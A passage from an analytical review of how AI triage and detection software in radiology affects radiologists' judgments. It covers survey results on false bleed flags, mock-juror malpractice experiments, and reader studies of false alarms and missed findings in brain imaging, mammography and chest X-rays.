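Frequent false flags may also have made the software seem worse at finding bleeds than it was. Only 21 respondents (32.3%) agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds, although it had flagged about three-quarters of the known bleeds in the earlier study. Some may have been thinking of how often a flag was right rather than how many bleeds were flagged.

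About half of the respondents trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. That is mostly sensible, given how often the flags are false. If a typical general radiologist sees no bleed on a flagged VA scan, the chance that there is one is about 3%, assuming the radiologist and the software make their mistakes independently. A second look may still be worthwhile, because rechecking 30 such scans at a minute each would take half an hour, and on average one of them would have a real bleed.

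The software can affect radiologists even when they distrust it. Twenty respondents (30.8%) said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, ten times as many as said they trusted a conflicting result. Second-guessing might lead a radiologist to find a missed bleed, but it might also lead them to consult a colleague unnecessarily or report a bleed that isn't there. In written comments, three respondents mentioned second-guessing or extra consultations.

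Just over half of the neuroradiologists agreed that the time spent on false flags outweighed the software's benefits, compared with about a quarter of the other radiologists (P = .03). Neuroradiologists may gain less from the software because they already find most bleeds, or their colleagues may ask them about doubtful flags.

Four respondents (6.2%), none of them neuroradiologists, said they checked a scan less carefully when the software labelled it negative. With so few respondents, the true share among similar radiologists could plausibly be from 2% to 15%.

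Even a much larger survey couldn't settle whether the software biases readings. Radiologists can search slightly less without noticing, and they won't remember a bleed they never saw. Some may also be reluctant to admit to a careless habit, even anonymously. In this survey, 23 respondents (35.4%) thought the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. That belief gives them a reason to search less hard, whether or not they think they are doing so.

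Effects that radiologists don't notice could also matter more than the ones they report. Suppose that the 6.2% who reported less scrutiny missed half of the unflagged bleeds they would otherwise have found. Across the 384 unflagged bleeds in the VA data, that would mean about 12 extra misses. If every radiologist instead missed 5% of those bleeds because of the software, there would be about 19 extra misses, even if they all sincerely reported reading negative scans as carefully as ever.

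### Deferring without being persuaded

Twenty-one survey respondents (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, but only two trusted it when its result conflicted with their own reading. So most of those who worried about overriding it didn't believe it was likely to be right.

Legal pressure can therefore produce deference without automation bias, by changing what radiologists are willing to report rather than what they believe. A radiologist may be confident that a flagged spot is a calcification but still write "possible haemorrhage", because a record of the flag could be used against them if they turn out to be wrong. Teaching radiologists how often the flags are false might correct beliefs distorted by automation bias, but it wouldn't remove the fear of having to defend a mistake in court.

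A flag that appears after the radiologist has signed the report can add to that fear without helping the diagnosis. It leaves a record that the software's result differed from the radiologist's. One respondent wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me."

### How mock jurors judged a missed flag

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether this fear is reasonable in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two invented malpractice cases, which the researchers gave to more than 1,300 members of the public. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a chest abnormality that turned out to be cancer. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

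The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of their case. One version had no AI. In two others the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two the AI found it. One version in each pair told participants how often the AI was wrong: 1% of its negative results if it had missed the abnormality, or 50% of its positive results if it had found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of each group that sided with the plaintiff.

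| Version of the case | Brain bleed (652 jurors) | Cancer (682 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the radiologist who missed the bleed fared significantly worse when the AI had found it than when there was no AI (P = .01). An AI that also missed the bleed had no clear effect on the defence.

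Telling jurors that half of the AI's positive results were wrong lowered the share siding with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case by 24 percentage points, to a level not significantly different from the one with no AI. In the cancer case, the shares fell by only six and seven points. With about 136 jurors in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

In the VA service, 79% of the flags were false, so a radiologist's lawyer could give the jury an even more favourable figure than the one in the experiment. The software's negative results were wrong 0.7% of the time, slightly less often than in the experiment. But the lawyer would need local figures, because the same software can have a very different rate of false flags at another hospital.

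The experiment covered only missed findings, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and reported a bleed that wasn't there, which could also harm a patient. But a radiologist who considered only these results would have a reason to call more flagged scans positive. This pressure favours commission errors, and there is no equally clear pressure to ignore a bleed that the software missed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety when radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI.

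### Reading before seeing the flag

The same team found that jurors also care about when the radiologist sees the flag. In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The hospital then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

Some jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others learned that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading (P = .0002). The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the plaintiff in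 the first experiment when the brain bleed case involved no AI.

In the double reading, unlike the single one, the radiologist looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it's unclear whether a single reading before the flag appears would protect a radiologist equally well. At the VA, where the overlay was visible during the reading, a radiologist might struggle to prove that they had formed an opinion first. Requiring two readings of every scan would also slow a service that already has trouble meeting its one-hour target.

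Mock jurors who read a short description are a rough guide to real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court. These experiments measured jurors' opinions and the survey measured radiologists' fears, so neither shows that legal worries change what radiologists write in their reports. To test that, researchers could give radiologists the same scans and flags, but tell some that the flags will stay in the patient's record and others that the hospital will delete them.

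## Reader experiments on false alarms

Reader experiments can measure how often a false flag leads a radiologist to report a disease that isn't there, which hospital records rarely show. The researchers know which of the software's outputs are wrong, and they can have the same people read the same images with and without the software's output.

### False marks on twenty brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers in Munich looked for aneurysms on twenty MRI scans of the brain's arteries. An aneurysm is a weak bulge in an artery wall that can burst. The readers used mdbrain, a commercial program that marks suspected aneurysms on the scans.

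Each of the 20 scans in the experiment had at least one mark. All the marks were correct on ten scans, and at least one was false on the other ten. The false marks were mistakes mdbrain had made at an outpatient practice, which the researchers picked from the practice's records. All were on normal anatomy that can resemble an aneurysm, such as a loop in a vessel or a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch begins.

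Each reader read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without. In each session they had the marks for half of the scans, so any benefit from practice should roughly cancel out. The researchers also made the marks more influential by showing the readers five sample cases with correct marks to build trust, not telling them what the study was about, and having them look at the marked images before the unmarked ones, so that a mark could anchor every reading.

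For each stretch of artery, the readers chose one of four ratings, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present", and said whether the patient needed a follow-up examination. The table shows their answers for the places with a false mark. The three readers in each group gave 30 ratings in total.

| Readers | "Certainly not present", without and with marks | Follow-up advised, without and with marks | Mean reading time for all scans, without and with marks |
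|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 and 7 | 10 and 22 | 228 s and 164 s |
| Moderately experienced | 18 and 14 | 11 and 12 | 157 s and 126 s |
| Very experienced | 19 and 19 | 11 and 9 | 154 s and 118 s |

The false marks made the nine readers significantly more suspicious overall (P = .01), mostly because of the inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology. These residents rated 63.3% of the falsely marked places as certainly clear without the marks but 23.3% with them (P = .002). The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers, which could be due to chance (P = .18), and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

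The residents also advised follow-up more than twice as often with the false marks as without them (P = .005). All 12 extra examinations were MRI scans. They advised catheter angiography, which is invasive, once with the marks and once without. In practice, these false marks would mainly have caused more scans and more worry.

Those P values are probably too low, because the statistical test treats the 30 ratings in each group as independent when they come from three people looking at ten marks. One very suggestible resident could account for much of the result. Kim and colleagues also didn't test directly whether the groups differed, although a fall of 12 ratings in one group and none in another is a large gap.

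Most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly not present" without the marks. Readers may have given that rating because they recognised the bulge as a harmless loop or because they never noticed it, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean they gave up a firm opinion. Residents probably overlook more, since without the marks they found only 69% of the real aneurysms. They may have noticed and judged some bulges for the first time because of the marks.

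All three groups read faster with the marks, by 43 seconds per scan on average. The paper doesn't give separate times for the scans with false marks. If readers had saved no time on those, they would have had to save about 87 seconds on each of the others, nearly half the usual time. They probably saved some time on the falsely marked scans too, although false flags were associated with longer readings at the VA.

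### What following the marks would cost

With the marks, the residents found every aneurysm, and their specificity fell from 81% to 66% (P = .20). Following the software arguably served them well on these twenty scans. But the researchers chose scans on which the software had found real aneurysms, and they didn't study the aneurysms it misses.

Aneurysms are also much rarer in practice. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one and that the software has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. They conclude that 11.3% of its positive results would be correct. This is slightly too high, because they divided the correct positives by the false positives instead of by all positives. The positive predictive value is 10.1%, or about one in ten.

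Under those assumptions, 1,000 patients would include 20 with an aneurysm and 162 with a false result. If residents advised follow-up for an extra 40% of the false results, as they did in the experiment, they would order about 65 unnecessary examinations. They would also find at most six more aneurysms. Whether the extra examinations are worthwhile depends on how many of those six aneurysms would have burst. The estimate is pessimistic, since residents who saw nine false results for every correct one would probably soon trust the software less.

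### Better discrimination or a lower threshold?

Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, describe a larger experiment than the Munich one, this time on head CT scans. Thirty readers from four British hospital trusts read 150 emergency scans from Oxford, 98 of which showed a critical abnormality such as a bleed, a skull fracture or an infarct (brain tissue damaged by a blocked artery). The readers were ten general radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and five radiographers, who operate the scanners. They read all the scans unaided, then again at least two weeks later with Qure.ai's program qER.

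The first image in the qER output shows whether the program found anything, much like a triage flag. The following images highlight the suspicious areas.

With qER, the readers' pooled sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7% (P < .001), and their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9% (P = .046). The average reader detected about seven more of the 98 abnormal scans and raised about three more false alarms on the 52 normal ones. Their discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues conclude that the readers had mainly lowered their threshold for calling a scan abnormal.

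A rough calculation supports them. In the standard model of signal detection, the reader's evidence for normal and abnormal scans follows two overlapping bell curves, and the reader calls a scan abnormal when the evidence passes a threshold. If the curves stay where they are, any gain in sensitivity lowers specificity by a predictable amount. The last column of the table gives the specificity that each group would have had if only the threshold had moved. The other figures are from the study's supplement, where Novak and colleagues break the results down by reader and finding.

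| Readers | Sensitivity, without and with qER | Specificity, without and with qER | Specificity if only the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 82.8% and 89.7% | 84.5% and 78.9% | 76% |
| General radiologists | 89.1% and 92.5% | 90.6% and 87.0% | 87% |
| Emergency clinicians | 81.0% and 88.0% | 79.2% and 75.2% | 70% |
| Radiographers | 75.7% and 89.9% | 87.9% and 74.0% | 72% |

The radiologists' results are almost exactly what a lower threshold for calling a scan abnormal would produce, although neither the change in sensitivity nor the change in specificity was statistically significant on its own. The emergency clinicians may have become slightly better at telling normal scans from abnormal ones. The radiographers gained the most sensitivity and lost the most specificity.

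The results for bleeds alone look better. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 91.6%, while specificity fell only from 94.6% to 93.1% (P = .27). If the readers had merely lowered their threshold for calling a bleed, specificity would have dropped to about 89%, so they probably did discriminate better. The improvement was much bigger by the published area under the curve, which rose from 0.853 to 0.956, but the unaided figure seems wrong. Without qER, the radiologists had an area of 0.842, yet they found 93.9% of the bleeds with a specificity of 97.3%. Readers that accurate should have an area of at least 0.91, so the confidence scores used to calculate it must not have matched their yes-or-no answers.

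Readers can get better at detecting bleeds without getting better at detecting critical abnormalities overall, because one scan can show several findings. If qER helps a reader notice a bleed on a scan they had already called abnormal because of a fracture, their overall score doesn't change. But on a normal scan, a false alarm about any of the findings counts against that score.

False alarms about infarcts did the clearest harm. The program wrongly flagged an infarct on 30% of the scans without one, and the readers' specificity for infarcts fell from 89.6% to 84.5% (P = .002). If all the extra false reports were on wrongly flagged scans, about one in six false infarct flags led a reader to report an infarct they would otherwise not have reported, compared with about one in thirteen for bleeds. An infarct often appears as a faint darkening, which is presumably easier to see by mistake than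 fresh blood, which is bright. Triage products that check for many findings could have the same problem if a few of their detectors are much less specific than the rest.

The program's errors caused missed bleeds as well as false alarms. Radiologists' sensitivity for bleeds within the brain tissue fell from 81.7% to 72.3% with qER, which found only 57.6% of them on its own.

All the readers saw the scans unaided first, so practice could have affected the comparison and probably explains some of the fall in average reading time, from 192 to 173 seconds. The study may also understate how often false flags mislead readers. The researchers left out scans with metal artefacts or signs of earlier brain surgery because these are known to cause errors in qER, and artefacts and surgical changes are common causes of false flags in hospitals. Qure.ai supported the study and employs some of the researchers,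 but the company wouldn't have wanted a fall in specificity.

### Does experience protect?

In an older and better-known experiment, even very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but it was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

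When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

This result may conflict less than it seems to with the Munich result, in which false marks left the very experienced readers' ratings unchanged overall. Dratsch and colleagues compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, and the radiologists didn't read any of them unaided. The gap of 37 percentage points for very experienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions, the help from correct ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. If these readers would have been right 65% of the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy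 by about 20 percentage points.

The 12 wrong suggestions also seem to have included some that were too low, which could hide a cancer. Those that were too high, the equivalent of false alarms, biased experienced readers much less. On the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. Experience reduced the effect of false alarms in both experiments, but only in Munich did it appear to remove the effect entirely. Munich had only three very experienced readers, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed there.

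The tasks also differ. A neuroradiologist can follow an artery from slice to slice and see that the marked bulge is only a loop. Radiologists have no equally decisive way to check whether a mammogram belongs in one BI-RADS category or the next, so a suggested category is harder to dismiss. The Munich readers were also unusually well qualified. The three most experienced had between three and ten years of experience in neuroradiology interventions, the field in which doctors treat aneurysms through catheters, and even the moderately experienced readers had one or two years.

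Years in practice may matter less than skill at the task. In the Oxford study, specificity fell by 5.1 percentage points among senior readers and 3.4 among middle-grade readers, so seniority did not appear to protect against the loss. But the senior group included emergency consultants, who have treated many head injuries but are not trained to report scans. The general radiologists lost less specificity than the radiographers.

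Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how much AI helped or hurt them overall. Experienced radiologists might still be harder to mislead with false alarms but gain less from correct flags, and the two effects could cancel out.

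In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience did better with AI than without it on 14 mammograms where the software had marked something harmless. Their specificity was 21% without AI and 39% with it six weeks later (P < .01). They did much worse with AI than without it on cancers that the software had missed.

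Without AI, the readers had wrongly suspected cancer on about four in five of these mammograms, so they had a lot of room to improve. Each AI mark also carried a score from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with AI. Readers may have taken the low scores to mean that cancer was unlikely, which a triage flag that is only present or absent can't convey. The researchers, quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute the result to a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. The design can't rule out that readers were just more cautious about recalling women the second time.

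### Too little weight on average

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues seems to point the other way, since radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight on average. To define the right weight, the researchers used the results for all the patients to estimate how often the disease was really present, according to the expert panel, for each combination of the AI's probability and the probability a radiologist had given without AI. An ideal reader would believe this estimate after seeing both probabilities. The researchers then compared it with the probability the radiologist actually gave when the AI's prediction was on the screen.

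The weights given earlier (0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own opinion, where 1 is ideal) come from a model in which radiologists ignored any overlap between the two. In two other models, radiologists allowed for the overlap. The weight on the AI was 0.25 in one and 0.53 in the other, still far below the weight on the radiologists' own opinion. Radiologists therefore underweighted the AI whichever model is right.

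The head CT example illustrates the size of the effect. The software's flag should multiply the odds of a bleed by 18. A general radiologist who sees no bleed should put the probability of one at 1.3% before seeing the flag and about 20% after, if the radiologist and the software make mistakes independently. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, the probability would rise only to about 5%, and a radiologist who gave the flag one and a half times its proper weight would raise it to about 50%.

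Both findings can be true because they cover different cases. A reader who gives the AI a quarter of the weight its accuracy warrants still becomes somewhat more suspicious of an image each time the AI raises a false alarm. Kim and colleagues measured suspicion in cases where the software was wrong, so any influence it had was harmful. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all the AI's predictions, and since the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, giving it more weight would usually have helped.

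Even an ideal reader would become more suspicious after seeing a false mark, because they don't know it's false. The Munich ratings therefore show that the marks influenced the residents, but not that they influenced them too much. To find that out, the researchers would have to compare the harm from false marks with the benefit of correct ones, in the proportions found in practice. The residents may well have given the marks about the right weight for a set in which at least half the scans had only correct marks. The same weight would be far too high in a clinic where one positive result in ten is correct.

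Treating the AI as an independent second opinion can also mislead a radiologist. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that prediction should make the radiologist more suspicious. But if the radiologist has already seen an obvious shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives 60% for shadows like that, the prediction should lower their suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that these two interpretations conflicted in 22.5% of the assessments. In those cases, showing the prediction moved radiologists further from the expert panel's diagnosis.

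AI also made the radiologists less accurate in cases where they were confident without it that a disease was absent. This resembles the Munich result, where most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly not present". A reader who is already confident and correct has little to gain from the AI, which can only introduce doubt.

Fear of lawsuits could produce a similar pattern if it made radiologists willing to raise their suspicions but not to lower them. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. It fit the data less well than their preferred model, because radiologists also became less suspicious when the AI gave a disease a very low probability. However, the radiologists' answers in the experiment could not affect a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

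The radiologists also differed a lot. AI made 48% of them more accurate on average and the rest less accurate or no better. A department could therefore have some radiologists who rely too much on flags and others who ignore them too often. Training everyone to be more sceptical would make the second group worse.

### From marks to triage flags

These experiments make it very likely that a visible triage flag can cause commission errors, but they don't show how often. Most of the outputs they tested give more information than a flag. A mark shows the reader where to look, which may largely explain why it influenced the residents in Munich. An alert about a whole scan gives no location, so a reader who searches and finds nothing suspicious has no particular spot to reconsider. But some triage products also show a key image or a heat map, which is closer to the marks that Kim and colleagues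 tested.

Timing could also make a difference. The Munich readers had to look at the marks first, whereas in one of the embolism networks the typical alert seems to have arrived several minutes into the reading. Readers who have already recognised a vessel loop are presumably harder to persuade that it is an aneurysm.

Disease was also common in the case sets. Nearly half of the Oxford scans contained a bleed, so about 82% of qER's bleed flags were correct. At the VA, where radiologists reported a bleed on 2.7% of scans, about 12% of the same program's flags would be correct. Readers have good reason to follow flags that are usually right. The VA radiologists, whose own software's flags were right about one time in five, dismissed most of them. The experiments may therefore overstate how likely a radiologist is to accept a given false flag in a setting like the VA, although the radiologist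 would see many more false flags there.

Sorting the worklist can recreate some of this enrichment. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists may subconsciously change their threshold when AI triages the worklist, because the sorted list contains a larger share of cancers than usual. A lower threshold makes sense for scans that are more likely to show disease, but it would be a problem if radiologists kept it for the rest of the queue.

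A false flag can also change the advice in a report without changing the diagnosis. In the simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their management advice to match the AI. Scoring only the diagnosis would have missed this effect.

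Experienced readers may be more vulnerable to false alarms than their ratings suggest. Two of the Munich radiologists said they would feel they had to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. The very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer follow-up examinations with the false marks than without them, but nothing they wrote went into a patient's record.

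## Reader experiments on findings the software missed

Unlike a false alarm, a cancer or bleed that the software misses gives the radiologist no prompt to check. In several experiments, readers using the software overlooked disease it had missed, although they or similar readers had found that disease without the software. The miss rate on these images was often 20 to 30 percentage points higher with the software, but most of the experiments were small, and none tested a triage flag.

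### Four lung cancers labelled "Normal"

Some of the Brown University researchers who ran the mock-jury experiments had earlier tested how radiologists react to wrong AI results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed a lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud.

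One of the researchers, not an AI system, chose the results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling eight healthy patients "Abnormal" and four with cancer "Normal". The radiologists thought they were evaluating several commercial programs. The six who took part were all co-authors of the paper but learned its true purpose only afterwards. The team excluded one radiologist who had suspected that the experiment was about the radiologists' behaviour.

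The researchers also told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would be saved in the patient's file, and in another session that they would be deleted. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
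| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

All three increases in missed cancers were statistically significant. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and each miss rate is based on only 20 readings (five radiologists each reading four cancers). The radiologists therefore missed the cancer in roughly one of 20 readings without AI, and in between four and seven when the AI wrongly labeled the case "Normal". The session without AI came first, so practice should have made misses rarer in the later sessions.

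Bernstein and colleagues planted the errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly on their own. They argue that this made the effect smaller than it would be in practice, and they may be right, because a radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow is probably easier to sway. But real software tends to miss the same faint findings that people miss, as in Geneva, and a wrong label can't cause a miss that would have happened without it. The experiment shows that a wrong label can make radiologists miss cancers they would nearly always find, but not how often that would happen with a real program.

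Following the label was also fairly sensible on this set. The "normal" label was correct for 37 of the 41 X-rays that had it, and the radiologists did better with AI than without it on X-rays where the AI result was correct.

### A saved result and a box

Radiologists missed more cancers when they thought the "Normal" result would stay on file than when they thought it would be deleted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = .13). The difference in false alarms was significant (P = .03), but it was only about two readings out of 40. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a disagreement would be recorded. The radiologists knew that no real patient's file was involved, so the effect could be stronger in a hospital.

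The lower miss rate with boxes (20.7% instead of 33.0%, P = .04) is harder to explain, because the four cancers the software missed were all labeled "Normal" and had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more for the unboxed ones. However, the box session always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. Practice or growing doubt about the software could account for the difference, which amounts to two or three readings.

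If boxes do help in this way, the FDA's ban on marking the original image could have a drawback, because the reader has to search every flagged scan in full.

### Breast cancers lost from an enriched list

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, breast radiologists read 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two of them decided together whether to recall the woman. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a Lunit program that scored each mammogram from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas.

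| | Sensitivity, before and after discussion | Specificity, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 64% and 61% | 96% and 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% and 81% | 67% and 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 78% and 75% | 85% and 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124, but they also recalled 23 fewer women with cancer. They missed 39 cancers they had recalled without AI and recalled 16 they had missed without it. Small invasive cancers accounted for most of the loss, with 15 fewer detected at 15 mm or less and 6 fewer above that size.

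False reassurance probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 84% to 78%, because the 84% was unusually high. The radiologists weren't told how many of the women had cancer, but they presumably noticed that many of the mammograms looked suspicious. The researchers think the radiologists subconsciously lowered their threshold for flagging a mammogram. The AI's threshold had been set to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, so its results pulled the readers back towards their usual threshold. Some of the cancers they missed only with AI were probably ones they would also have missed in ordinary screening. Even with AI, they flagged many more cancers than the original readers had.

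Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the Oxford head scans, the radiologists' sensitivity would have fallen from 81% to about 60% if they had only raised their threshold until specificity after discussion went from 67% to 86%. It fell only to 75%, so they were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts with the AI than without it, even though they missed more cancers.

In ordinary screening, readers would start close to the AI's own threshold, so there would be less of a general shift. The reassurance about individual cancers could be just as strong, or stronger. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, as saying that misses become more common as disease becomes rarer. Wolfe puts the prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%, compared with 50% in this study. (The original readers also knew about symptoms and earlier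 biopsies, which the study radiologists didn't, so the cancer-rich list can't explain the whole difference between them.)

A colleague's opinion can also falsely reassure a radiologist. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. This is some evidence that readers don't generally defer to AI. But the estimate combines missed cancers with false alarms, and readers may be sceptical of only the false alarms.

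### An older program that left cancers unmarked

A British trial had 50 readers interpret 180 mammograms with and without R2 ImageChecker, an early program that marked suspicious areas. The program missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to study how readers reacted. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 mammograms. Thirty showed a cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those.

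Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's output and found only 52% of the cancers on average. The researchers couldn't tell whether using the software had made the readers miss cancers or the cancers were very hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to read the same mammograms without it. The second group was significantly more sensitive, especially for cancers the program had missed. For those missed cancers, according to Bernstein and colleagues, 46% of readers without the software indicated cancer, compared with 21% of readers with it.

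The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group, which read without the software, only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. The others were mostly radiographers and breast clinicians. If radiologists are better at finding cancers, this imbalance would have hidden some of the software's harm. But the readers without the software might have been more willing to recall women in general, which would have exaggerated the harm.

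The readers with the software also had good reason to trust it more than they should have. They knew it from the trial, where it missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers had tried to keep them from noticing that it now missed two-thirds. Hospital radiologists could face a similar problem if a program's accuracy fell after an update. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whom Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook such a change once they are used to a program that performs well.

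The original trial of this software found no significant difference in average sensitivity or specificity, but a later re-analysis of its data found that the software's effect depended on the reader and the cancer. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) estimated that the software raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. They estimated that it lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers, most of which the software had missed.

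The second estimate comes from only 90 pairs of readings, and the researchers set the cutoff between the groups after looking at the data. They also picked out the best readers by their scores without the software. Some of those six had probably been lucky and would have scored lower in another session even without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues don't think this mattered much, because the relationship between readers' overall scores and their sensitivity wasn't statistically significant. But it was close (P = .08), and a test with only 50 readers could have missed a real relationship. I think it's plausible that the software harms the best readers' performance, but the idea needs a new test.

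Overall sensitivity can hide this kind of harm. If a program finds 90% of cancers, a 30-point rise in misses among the other 10% lowers overall sensitivity by three points, and correct marks can easily offset that by helping readers find more of the 90%.

### How a missing mark could lead to a miss

A reader might miss an unmarked cancer because they stop searching sooner, because they look mainly where there are marks, or because they notice the cancer and then discount it. Eye tracking can help to tell these causes apart. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* explains that researchers traditionally distinguish abnormalities that a reader looked at too briefly to recognise from those the reader looked at long enough to recognise but dismissed. A reader may also never look at the abnormality.

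The evidence that radiologists search for less time with AI is mixed. In the Swedish study, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI. But the AI session came second, so practice could explain part of the fall, and the average includes all the healthy women whom the AI helped the radiologists clear correctly.

In a British breast-screening experiment, Taib and colleagues tested readers on 14 cancers that the software had missed. Median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (P < .01), and readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 instead of 0.47 times per second (P = .03). The researchers attribute the readers' misses to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the sensitivity, and it doesn't show whether readers ever looked at the cancers. AuntMinnie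 reports that each fixation was also shorter on the cancers the software missed, while the researchers' abstract reports this for the false alarms.

Two eye-tracking studies differ on whether marks narrow the radiologist's search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of radiologists reading screening mammograms. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, looked longer at the cancers and covered less of the rest of the breast. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite on chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lung nodule, three radiologists found it sooner than without the box, but then looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer. They always read with the boxes first,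 so practice may partly explain why they were faster without them.

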